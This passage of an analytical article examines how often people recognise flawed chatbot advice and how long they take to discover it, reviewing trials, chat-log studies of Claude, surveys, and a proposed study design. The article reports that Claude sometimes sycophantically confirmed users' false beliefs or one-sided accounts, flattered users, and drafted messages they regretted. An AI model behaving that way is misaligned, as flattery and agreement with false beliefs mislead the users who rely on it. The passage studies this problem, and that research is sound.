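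Participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Their surprise may have meant that the AI had suggested something they hadn't thought of, though surprise could in principle also warn people that something is wrong with an answer. Participants also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them, but this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't vary the flattery themselves.

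### Why following advice doesn't measure recognition

The trial can't show how often people recognise flawed advice, because the researchers tried to remove harmful advice. A small language model checked each reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a new one if the checker flagged it. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09 percent of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these harmful replies.

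Even if the researchers had let these replies through, 22 people would have been too few to estimate a recognition rate. If 11 of them had doubted the advice, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. The researchers would have had to recruit about 21,000 participants to find 200 such people.

Harmful advice is a narrower category than flawed advice. The filter's designers defined harm by departures from best practice and potential for physical or psychological injury, so the answer that cost Suzy part of her pension might have passed the filter. The 0.09 percent figure also leaves out any harmful replies the filter missed, since the researchers reviewed only those it rejected.

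The researchers trained the filter on examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors, who often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject. The researchers excluded the graders who agreed least with the others and dropped the most disputed examples. The filter then distinguished safe advice from clearly harmful advice 96 percent of the time, but a version that rated advice on a five-level scale was right only 70 percent of the time. Researchers who want to measure whether people recognise ordinary flaws will need judges who agree more closely than these graders did.

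Someone who didn't follow the advice hadn't necessarily doubted it. A man who planned to join a running club may have hurt his knee or lost interest. If researchers counted everyone who didn't follow the advice as a doubter, they would conclude that about 24 percent of people doubted advice that was almost all harmless.

This also makes it hard to interpret the effect of personal details. People followed advice slightly more often when the AI had more details about them, perhaps because the advice suited them better. They might also have followed bad advice more often from an AI that seemed to know them, but the filter left almost no bad advice to test this with.

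### Well-being as a substitute for discovery

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into a single well-being score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. The researchers detected no difference at the follow-up. In every group, about 6 to 8 percent of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety than at the start.

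People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Rare bad advice would barely change an average well-being score. If the 22 participants had seen the harmful replies and each had lost a full point of well-being, a large drop on this scale, the average for the whole sample would have fallen by only 0.01 points. The trial's estimate of the difference between the groups had a margin of about 0.05 points either way, so a few people could have been seriously harmed even though the trial found no difference. The trial also could not detect harm that takes longer than three weeks to appear, as most problems with a pension do.

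Researchers can simulate the long-term effects of financial advice instead of waiting years to observe them. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote prompts asking an AI for financial advice. The researchers calculated that people who followed the answers over a lifetime would generally end up with more savings. The AI did less well on complicated requests, such as how to cope with losing a job, where its advice didn't always match what human experts would suggest.

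A simulation can show how much a person would lose by following flawed advice, and in which year the loss would begin, without anyone having to live through it. But it can't show whether the person would notice the loss or connect it with the advice.

### What users say when they come back

Users who discover that advice was wrong sometimes return to the chatbot to complain, so chat records can show discoveries that no experiment would catch. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

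The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users in any of three ways. The AI might give users false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Users might let it make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or they might hand over personal decisions and actions, for example by asking for the exact words to send to someone they are dating.

One Claude model discarded conversations that had little to do with these questions, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found a moderate or severe risk, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. It then summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading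 private chats.

Sharma and colleagues compared the stronger model's ratings with human ratings on a test set, and more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on severe cases. They warn against treating their rates as precise.

The most common severe risk was false belief, which the model found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those on health and wellness, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

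These rates can include sound advice, because a message to an ex-partner could count as a risk just because the AI wrote it, even if a counsellor would have approved of it. False beliefs are closer to what competent judges would reject. They arose mostly because Claude agreed with something the user already believed, and less often because it invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which Claude had no way of knowing.

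In conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false belief, most users built on what Claude told them, and few challenged it or tested it against reality. This suggests a low recognition rate, but the way the conversations were selected may make the rate look lower than it is. If a user had objected early and Claude had corrected itself, the model rating the conversation might have rated the risk as mild, which would have excluded the conversation from this group.

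### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

Of the 1.5 million conversations in the sample, the model flagged roughly 720 (0.048 percent) for signs that users had adopted a false belief and roughly 270 (0.018 percent) for signs that they had acted against their own values.

In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or helped write. Many regretted it at once. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and often reported that the other person had rejected or blocked them.

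In another group of about 50, users had come to believe, for example, that the police or intelligence services were watching them, or that someone was secretly in love with them. Some ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs. The harms that followed included lost money and legal trouble, yet most users still held these beliefs afterwards.

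The difference is probably due largely to feedback. Someone who sends a clumsy message may get an angry reply within the hour, and can reread the words that caused it. But a man who believes the police are following him can take almost any event as further proof, including a friend's attempt to talk him out of the belief. People may therefore take much longer to discover flawed advice when it changes how they interpret later events.

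However, the way the researchers identified these cases exaggerates the contrast. Regret was one of the main signs that a user had acted against their own values, so the researchers could easily miss users who were content with their messages. For false beliefs, the signs included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who haven't discovered their mistake. The two groups therefore can't be used to calculate what share of users discovers either kind of mistake.

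People can also regret sending a message even when the advice behind it was sound. A former partner who doesn't want to hear from them may reject them however good the wording is, and outcome bias will then make the advice look worse.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation as the advice. They would have missed anyone who realised the mistake a month later and started a new chat, told a friend or said nothing. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

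Chat records therefore mostly contain the shortest discovery delays. In the earlier example, users discovered 5 percent of the discoverable flaws each month, or about one in 600 per day. If a typical conversation ends within a day, almost every case is censored before the user has had a realistic chance to discover the flaw.

### What a thumbs-up is worth

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations rated this way, collected between late 2024 and late 2025, and compared the share of positive ratings with the average.

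| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that the harm had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

If the conversations in the middle column contained flawed advice and a thumbs-down counts as a doubt, then users doubted flawed advice less often than other answers, which means a d′ below zero. Neither assumption is quite right, since a risk isn't the same as a flaw and a thumbs-down may mean only that a program didn't run. But the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so complaints about faulty code don't explain it.

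In the experiment with two funds, by contrast, investors rated bad advice slightly lower than good advice. They had figures they could check. A user who asks Claude to confirm that her sister is jealous of her has no such figures, and may be pleased to hear that she is right. Ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide to some flaws in advice but misleading about others.

The ratings in the last column depend partly on what the user already knew. People who had regretted a message gave fewer positive ratings, and their regret was often the reason the model had put them in that column. People who had adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed anything wrong. A low rating from someone who has acted on advice may therefore be useful evidence that they discovered a problem with it, but a high rating is weak evidence that the advice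 was sound.

Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose during 2025, particularly from about June. Newer Claude models may have been partly responsible, but users may also have confided in Claude more, or different people may have been giving ratings. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will click to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining ratings.

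If users approve of disempowering replies, training a chatbot on what users prefer could make those replies more common. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts what people would like and is used to help train the chatbot, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the model didn't strongly favour them, but it didn't correct for users' approval of them either.

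### Conversations that ask for guidance

Anthropic's study of personal guidance looked more closely at conversations in which people wanted to know what to do. A classifier found 37,657 of them from March and April 2026. Health and wellness made up 27 percent, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent.

Many of the questions were high-stakes, including ones about doses of medicine, infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt. Claude usually acknowledged its limits and recommended seeing a professional, but some users said they had turned to it because they couldn't reach or afford one. These users have fewer ways to find out that an answer was wrong. Only 22 percent of people mentioned having looked for support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources, although others may have done so without telling Claude.

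Another Claude model judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing one side of the story. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of all guidance conversations, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up about an eighth of all guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

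These rates can't be compared directly with the 8 percent that Sharma and colleagues found for relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic counted any sycophancy in conversations where people asked what to do, while the earlier study counted moderate and severe risks in all conversations on the subject. Both studies used a Claude model to grade Claude. The grader could miss the same problems as the model it was grading, and humans checked only a small part of its work.

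The study also recorded when users pushed back, which is the closest a chat record comes to showing users' doubt. They did so in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without.

A user's objection can lead Claude to correct a flawed answer, but it can also lead Claude to abandon a sound one. A man who is rightly told that he owes his wife an apology might argue until Claude agrees that he doesn't. His objection would be a false alarm, and he would leave with worse advice than he had at first. To calculate a recognition rate from objections, researchers would need independent judges to decide whether each original answer was flawed.

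Anthropic used these patterns to train newer models. When made to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training, because other things had changed too. Figures from one generation of a chatbot may be out of date for the next.

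Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead, or what they did after the conversation. The company suggests interviewing users some time after they have received guidance. Interviews could pick up what users later discover about the advice but never mention in the chat, provided that the interviewers also know whether the advice was flawed.

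### Surveys by companies

Surveys can reach people months or years after the advice, including those who never went back to the chatbot. In July 2026 the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults for Uswitch, a price comparison service. It asked the 837 who had used AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever told them something wrong that led to "a real problem". Of these, 23 percent said yes, 64 percent said no and 13 percent weren't sure.

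A "no" can come from people with very different experiences:

| What happened | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The user spotted the flaw and ignored the advice | No |
| The user followed flawed advice and was lucky | No |
| The user followed flawed advice, suffered a loss and learned why | Yes |
| The user followed flawed advice, suffered a loss and never learned why | No |
| The user followed sound advice, had bad luck and blamed the chatbot | Yes |

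The question therefore leaves out flaws that people recognised at once and flaws they never discovered. It counts real problems that people noticed late and an unknown number of false alarms.

Suppose that 23 out of 100 users say yes, but eight of them got sound advice and are blaming it for bad luck. The other 15 have discovered a real flaw. If everyone harmed by flawed advice eventually finds out, 15 people were harmed. If only one in four finds out, 60 were. The survey result is the same either way, so we can't tell from it whether chatbots rarely cause harm or users rarely discover it.

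Uswitch's headline figure of more than five million people harmed was based on about 190 people who had said yes. Roughly 48 of them reported a financial loss, from which the company estimated 1.3 million losses nationwide. It published the figures with tips from its own technology expert, who recommended getting a second opinion from a human. Uswitch helps people choose deals, so it competes with chatbots for their attention. That is a reason to look closely at the question it asked, though the answers may still be true.

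In another result relevant to how people discover mistakes, 18 percent of all British adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without checking it with anyone else. That is about four in ten of the 43 percent who had asked for such advice.

The survey by Pearl.com, the source of the 19 percent who reported losing more than $100, is harder to interpret. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that 20 percent of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI. If both figures refer to everyone surveyed, 19 out of every 20 people who acted on the advice lost money, which isn't plausible. Respondents may have understood the two questions differently, or the percentages may refer to different groups. Pearl let respondents decide what counted as bad advice and didn't ask how they lost the money. Pearl sells professional services, so it may benefit if people distrust chatbot advice.

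Pearl also asked about health, and according to FA Magazine (2025), 22 percent of respondents had followed medical advice from AI that was "later proven wrong". This describes learning later that advice was wrong more directly than a financial loss does, but it is unclear who proved the advice wrong.

NerdWallet, a personal finance company that also has an interest in the subject, commissioned a survey from The Harris Poll. Among Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 29 percent said it had hurt their finances, 39 percent said it had helped, and 32 percent saw no impact, according to KJRH, a local news outlet in Oklahoma. In Pearl's survey, 19 percent of all respondents reported a loss. That figure would have been only about 6 percent if, as in NerdWallet's survey, 29 percent of those who acted on AI advice had been hurt by it.

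The people who saw no impact could include many who haven't yet found a flaw in the advice, such as savers who chose an expensive fund last year.

People can also report both satisfaction and harm. Fortune (2025) reported that 80 percent of millennials and members of Generation Z who had used AI for financial advice said it had helped, but that over half had made a bad decision. Someone who received several pieces of advice could be correct in reporting both.

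### Independent surveys

Polling and research organisations with no competing service to sell have mostly asked about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, nearly all users of health chatbots found the information helpful. In an earlier Pew poll that asked about accuracy, reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18 percent of those who got health information from chatbots rated it very or extremely accurate, while 23 percent said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. Although these were different polls, people evidently don't need to think an answer is accurate to find it helpful.

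In late 2025, Gallup and West Health surveyed more than 5,500 American adults and asked the question that comes closest to measuring recognition. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 11 percent of those who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days had received advice they believed was unsafe. Unlike the Uswitch question, this one counts people who noticed the danger before anything went wrong. The 30-day period also makes the advice easier to remember.

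No clinician checked the advice, so some of the 11 percent who reported unsafe advice may have been wrong. The figure also leaves out people who received unsafe advice but didn't recognise it. If a company made its chatbot's dangerous answers more convincing, fewer users would report unsafe advice, and the chatbot would appear to have become safer.

About a third of the recent users trusted AI health information, a third distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4 percent strongly trusted it, yet 14 percent said that in the past 30 days AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider that they would otherwise have made. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 2,407 people answered the question about skipped visits.

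Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which about 42 percent of people who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional. Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary, and skipping them saved time and money. In other cases, a professional might have found that the advice was wrong.

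## A study that would measure both rate and delay

None of the studies described so far measured both how often people recognise flawed advice and how long they take to discover the flaws they miss at first. Medical researchers have come close. Some have surveyed patients about mistakes in their records without checking the records. In *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients found errors, but privacy rules prevented the researchers from learning the true error rate.

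In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) had independent judgements of harm but not the patients' views. Physicians reviewed 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care rather than by the disease. The researchers found 18 of these events when they searched patients' complaints and claims and staff incident reports. Many patients may have noticed an injury and not reported it. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42 percent of people who had found an error or omission in their record did nothing about it.

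A study of AI advice could combine the two approaches by grading the advice and asking recipients about it. The design proposed below uses existing methods from medicine, ecology and software testing. These methods may fit together less well in practice than on paper.

### From the conversation to the reveal

The researchers recruit people who already ask chatbots for advice, so that the study doesn't lead anyone to rely on one. With the participants' consent, software saves each conversation, its date and the model version.

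Straight after a conversation, participants say what they intend to do, rate how likely a competent adviser would be to reject the answer, and give a reason for their rating. The Dutch study shows why the reason matters. Seventy of the adverse events involved patients who had complained or appeared in a report, but for 52 of those events the complaint or report was about something else. Similarly, a user might doubt Suzy's pension answer because it seemed too long, without noticing that it ignored her spouse.

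Experts then grade the answers without knowing what the user thought of them or what happened afterwards. They consider what the user told the chatbot and what a competent adviser would have asked.

Interviewers, who don't know the grades, contact participants after one week, three months and a year. They can borrow a method from *Using novel Canadian resources to improve medication reconciliation at discharge*, the plan for a trial on side effects of medicines. Interviewers in that trial ask an open question about any new health problem before going through specific symptoms. In this study, they would first ask how the decision had turned out, then whether the participant would make it again, and finally whether anything had been wrong with the advice.

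At the last interview, participants describe any flaw they now see, when they noticed it and how. The researchers show them the grade only afterwards, because some people who saw it first would say they had known all along. The researchers record a discovery delay for participants who describe the flaw before seeing the grade, and censor the delay at one year for those who learn of it from the grade.

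The interviews give a range instead of an exact date. Someone who had noticed nothing at three months but knew at a year could have found out at any time in between. Asking what revealed the flaw can narrow this down, since a bill or a letter has a date on it.

### Natural, planted and hypothetical errors

Researchers can study errors that chatbots make on their own, errors they plant themselves, and errors in written cases about other people.

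| Source of the flaw | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Real errors with real stakes | Rare, and dangerous ones require a warning |
| Planted | Researchers know the flaw and choose at random who gets it | Must be harmless, so the stakes are low |
| Hypothetical | Can include dangerous errors | Nobody lives with the advice, so there is no discovery delay |

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs testers miss. Suppose they add 100 bugs to a program, and the testers find 40 of these and 20 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the program contained 50 real bugs. If real bugs are half as easy to find, it contained 100. The same uncertainty applies to errors planted in AI advice, which may be cruder than natural ones and so easier to spot.

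A planted error must do no harm even if the user acts on it. For example, the chatbot could tell someone that a form is available only by phone when it is also online. Following this advice would waste a few minutes. Safe errors are harder to devise for relationship advice, because users can't take back a message they have sent, so the study may have to use hypothetical cases instead.

Using all three kinds lets researchers measure how much the setting matters. They could remove the personal details from naturally occurring flawed answers and show them to other participants as hypothetical cases. If the original users recognised 20 percent of the flaws and the other participants 35 percent, experiments with written cases probably overstate recognition. Part of the gap could come from the other participants' distance from the problem, or from knowledge that only the original user had. To reliably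 detect a difference between 20 and 30 percent, the researchers would need about 290 flawed answers in each group.

### How many people the study needs

The number of flawed answers needed to estimate a recognition rate p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate of 20 percent to within 5 points requires a sample of about 246 (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). A margin of 2 points would require more than 1,500.

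These figures count flawed answers, not participants. Suppose 1 percent of participants receive a flawed answer, which is about the share who would have received a harmful reply in the British trial without its filter. The study would then need about 25,000 participants, or about 74,000 to produce separate estimates for health, money and relationships.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on how common flawed answers are. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security. About one answer in ten earned less than 65 percent of the available points. If one participant in ten met a flawed answer, about 2,500 participants would be enough. The 65 percent cut-off is arbitrary, and advice on hacked accounts may be better or worse than advice on pensions, so a small pilot study should come first. Recording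 ten conversations from each person instead of one would reduce the number of people needed about tenfold.

The formula assumes that each flawed answer is a separate case. If a chatbot gives the same wrong pension rule to many people, their reactions will be similar, so each one adds less information. When each flaw appears in m conversations and the reactions to it have a correlation of ρ, researchers should multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five conversations per flaw and a correlation of 0.2, the required sample rises from 246 cases to about 440.

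Grading would be the largest expense. Two experts who each spent ten minutes on each of 25,000 conversations would need more than 8,000 hours between them. An AI model could screen the conversations first, but it might miss the same subtle flaws that users miss, which would make the measured recognition rate too high. The experts should also grade a random sample of the answers that the model passed. If it passed 23,000 and they graded 2,000 of those, each flaw they found would count as 11.5. This weighting would correct the bias but make the estimate less precise.

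All participants have to rate the AI's answer at the start, because nobody knows then which answers are flawed. After the grading, researchers need to follow only the people with flawed answers and a similar number with sound ones, about 500 in total. Including people with sound answers lets researchers measure the false alarm rate and prevents interviewers from guessing the grade.

Of the 246 flawed answers, users would miss about 197. If half of these were discoverable, at 5 percent a month as in the earlier example, users would discover about 45 within a year. The study would then estimate the share discovered by that point at 23 percent, give or take 6 points. Researchers could not tell from this how many of the remaining 152 users will ever find out.

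### The duty to warn

A researcher who sees that a participant has received dangerous advice has to tell them, which ends the delay the study is trying to measure. Suppose a grader reads Suzy's conversation a week after she has claimed her pension. She could miss the deadline for withdrawing her claim if the researchers wait until the one-year interview to tell her, but if they tell her now, they learn only that she hadn't noticed the flaw in the first week.

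A warning censors the case on the day it arrives. This censoring may be related to how quickly people discover flaws, because researchers warn them about the most serious flaws first. Leaving out serious flaws makes typical delays look longer if those flaws tend to come to light quickly, and shorter if they come to light slowly. Researchers should therefore report delays separately by severity, and decide in advance which grades of severity require a warning within a day, which require one before a deadline passes, and which can wait until the end of the study.

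Luettgau and colleagues had an easier task because they supplied the chatbot and could filter its replies. They also told participants after each session how to get mental health support. An observational study can offer the same support, but filtering the advice would remove what the study is meant to measure. Participants would have received the advice anyway, so the study doesn't create the danger, but researchers who learn of dangerous advice become responsible for acting on it. They could leave the conversations ungraded for a year to avoid finding out, but an ethics committee would probably object to their collecting dangerous advice without reading it.

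Researchers could avoid this problem by studying old conversations, since many users have chats from years ago saved in their accounts. They could ask users what they now think of the advice, grade it straight afterwards and warn them at once if necessary. The delay would then have passed before any researcher knew of the danger. However, old chats come from old models, people misremember when they found something out, and the study would miss users who died or deleted their chats, who could include some of those harmed most.

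Planting errors involves deceiving participants. Researchers can ask at the outset for permission to make harmless changes to some answers, and correct each one within days. This request may make participants more suspicious of the answers they receive. Researchers could measure that effect by adding a comparison group that agrees only to have its conversations recorded and receives no planted errors.

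Conversations about relationships also contain facts about partners and relatives who never agreed to take part. Researchers should remove names before grading. They should contact the other person only with the user's permission, and not at all if there are signs of abuse.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody finds

Experts miss flaws too, but a method called capture-recapture can estimate the total number of flaws from two lists. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. For flaws, the equivalent is the share of one list that also appears on the other.

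Suppose that experts find 60 flaws in a set of conversations, users find 20, and 12 are on both lists. Users found 12 of the experts' 60, or 20 percent. If they found 20 percent of all flaws, their 20 must come from a total of 100:

N = 60 × 20 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 68 different flaws, so about 32 have escaped everyone. With small numbers, statisticians prefer a version by Chapman, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to estimate how many cases of the disease two reporting systems had missed:

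N = (60 + 1)(20 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 98

The 95 percent interval runs from 69 to 126, so the number of flaws that nobody found could be almost none or nearly 60.

The calculation assumes that a flaw the experts find is no more likely than any other to be found by users. That is seldom true, because some flaws are easy for everybody. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that such differences between cases make the lists overlap too much. Suppose there are really 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard:

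| Flaws | Total | Experts find | Users find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 36 (90%) | 12 (30%) | 10.8 |
| Hard | 160 | 24 (15%) | 8 (5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 20 | 12 |

The researchers would see the same three numbers as before, 60, 20 and 12, and would again estimate 100 flaws when there are 200. They would therefore put the recognition rate at 20 percent when users had found only 10 percent of the flaws. The overlap comes mostly from the easy flaws, so it gives little information about the hard ones.

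*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied Chapman's formula to two automatic searches of the same 2,000 markets. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of 91. The paper uses this figure only to diagnose how the searches fail, since dependence between the searches would make the total too low. An estimate for AI advice is likewise best read as a minimum.

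A third list helps researchers detect the dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, although it found only one study that had used three. For advice, the third list could come from an AI reviewer or from official records, such as later corrections to a tax return. This source should detect flaws in a different way from the experts, because one that detects the same flaws adds little.

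*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* sets out the method's other conditions for hospital data. Every case must be real, both sources must use the same definition, and the researchers must correctly match the cases that appear in both. Users' lists will contain false alarms, so a second panel has to check the flaws that only users reported. There are eight of these in the example, and if four turn out to be sound advice, the estimate falls from 100 to 80.

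Both lists must also cover the same conversations. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* compared five ways of finding adverse events and found no overlap between the events they identified. But the reviewers read only 150 records from 4,095 patients, so they had little chance of finding the events that other patients reported.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, estimate how likely the next user of a program is to meet a bug that no tester has met, without counting the hidden bugs. They divide the number of bugs reported exactly once by the total number of reports. For advice, experts could sort the 246 flawed answers by type. If 37 types appeared only once, about 15 percent of future flawed answers would be of a type that the study hadn't seen. The estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the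 safer direction, but it can be too low in any one study, as it was 47 percent of the time in the paper's simulation with 25 reports. It also can't account for flaws that the experts can't see.

### What could distort the results

Asking people whether they doubt an answer can create the doubt. To measure this effect, researchers could wait three months before asking a random fifth of participants, then compare how many people in each group know of the flaw by then. The fifth who were asked late wouldn't count towards the recognition rate, so the study would need about 31,000 participants instead of 25,000. Even then, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. Planted errors are better for measuring this effect because researchers can give them to as many people as they like.

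The British trial lost about 5 percent of its participants in two to three weeks. A study that lost 5 percent of its remaining participants every three weeks would have about 41 percent left after a year. Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest possible discovery rates by assuming that none or all of the missing people discovered their flaws. Suppose 200 users each missed a flaw, 150 of them stayed for the year, and 45 of those 150 discovered the flaw they had missed. The discovery rate would be 30 percent among those who stayed. Among all 200, it would be 22.5 percent if none of the missing 50 discovered their flaw and 47.5 percent if all of them did.

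Memory is less of a problem if researchers compare participants' later accounts with what they wrote at the time. A man who remembers being suspicious from the start may have rated the answer as almost certainly sound. Researchers should use his first rating to judge whether he recognised the flaw.

People can also blame advice for losses it didn't cause. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, an interviewer records what went wrong for the patient, and the researchers then classify the cause and whether anyone could have prevented it. In a study of advice, participants would describe the loss and what they think caused it. A discovery would count only if their explanation matched the flaw the experts had found. If Suzy blamed the chatbot for losses caused by a fall in the stock market, that wouldn't count as discovering that it had ignored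 her spouse.

Companies may replace a model several times during a one-year study. The researchers should record which version gave each answer, and regularly ask the current model a fixed set of questions. Recognition rates may go out of date quickly, since they depend on how convincing each model is. Measured delays may stay accurate for longer when they depend on events outside the chatbot. For example, a Roth conversion that raises someone's Medicare premium does so two years later, whichever model recommended it. If the researchers report delays by type of flaw, readers can apply them to a newer model whose advice has the same types of flaw in different proportions.

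### Who grades when the AI is better

Expert grades are only useful if the experts can tell which answers are wrong. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that outperforms physicians on difficult cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how it works step by step, choosing questions and tests and revising its hypotheses. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 complex cases. Physicians found it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

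If such physicians graded the AI's answers from their own knowledge, they could reject many correct ones. A user who rightly trusted one of those answers would then count as having missed a flaw.

Microsoft's researchers avoided this by using the final diagnosis published with each case. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge scored each answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale and counted it as correct if the difference would leave treatment largely unchanged. Physicians graded 112 of the same diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, in four cases because they thought it was too strict. A judge can therefore be weaker than the system it grades if someone else has already supplied the correct answer.

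A later diagnosis can show that an earlier one was wrong without showing that the advice was flawed. The study could use two panels to separate these questions. The first would use the final diagnosis to identify the fact or test that would have revealed it. The second would decide, without knowing the diagnosis, whether a competent adviser should have asked for that fact or test at the time.

The comparison with physicians is also limited because, as EconoTimes points out, Microsoft tested individual physicians and not teams of specialists. A panel that includes the right specialist and has plenty of time should do better than a generalist working alone. AI reviewers from other companies could suggest possible flaws for the panel to check, since confirming that two drugs interact is often easier than thinking of the interaction. When the experts and the AI reviewers still disagree, the researchers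 should mark the answer as disputed and calculate the recognition rate both with and without those answers.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients. If the researchers also asked the patients what they doubted in the system's advice, they would have most of what they need to calculate a recognition rate.

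### Standards and follow-up for each subject

| Subject | Reference standard | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Clinical guidelines and a panel with the patient's history, plus later diagnoses | One month for medicines, a year or more for missed diagnoses |
| Money | Arithmetic and official rules where they settle the matter, otherwise a planners' checklist | At least three years, plus old conversations |
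| Relationships | Flaws that nearly all counsellors reject, plus the other person's account where safe | One week for messages, a year or more for break-ups and estrangements |

The Canadian trial of medicines interviews patients 25 to 30 days after they leave hospital, because most side effects appear early. One month would be too short to judge advice to ignore a symptom, because a late cancer diagnosis can take far longer to surface. In finance, a three-year follow-up would cover several tax returns and the rise in Suzy's Medicare premium. Few studies could wait until she is 79, so researchers would have to simulate the later losses. In relationships, someone who cuts off a brother may not reconsider for years.

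Checklists make it easier to grade omissions. For each question in HelpBench, an expert listed what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and a second expert checked the list. An answer loses points for leaving out something important, so a grader with a similar checklist for pension questions would catch the flaw in Suzy's answer. When an AI grader used the HelpBench checklists, its scores correlated more strongly with the experts' on facts (0.96) than on tone and relevance (0.78). AI grading may therefore be safer for pension rules than for advice about a quarrel.

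Some answers will remain impossible to grade. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, checked 3,129 car recommendations against the buyers' stated requirements for the transmission or driven wheels. They confirmed 34 conflicts and 356 matches, and left the other 2,739 unresolved or in separate categories, often because they couldn't tell which version of the car the AI meant. They also distinguish requirements from preferences. A five-seat car is wrong for a family of six, but a roomier car isn't wrong just because someone else would have bought a cheaper one. Personal advice involves more preferences than buying a car does, so researchers should expect many answers they can't call flawed or sound. If they leave these out, the recognition rate will describe only clear-cut flaws, which are probably the easiest for users to spot.

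## How recognition and delay should shape oversight

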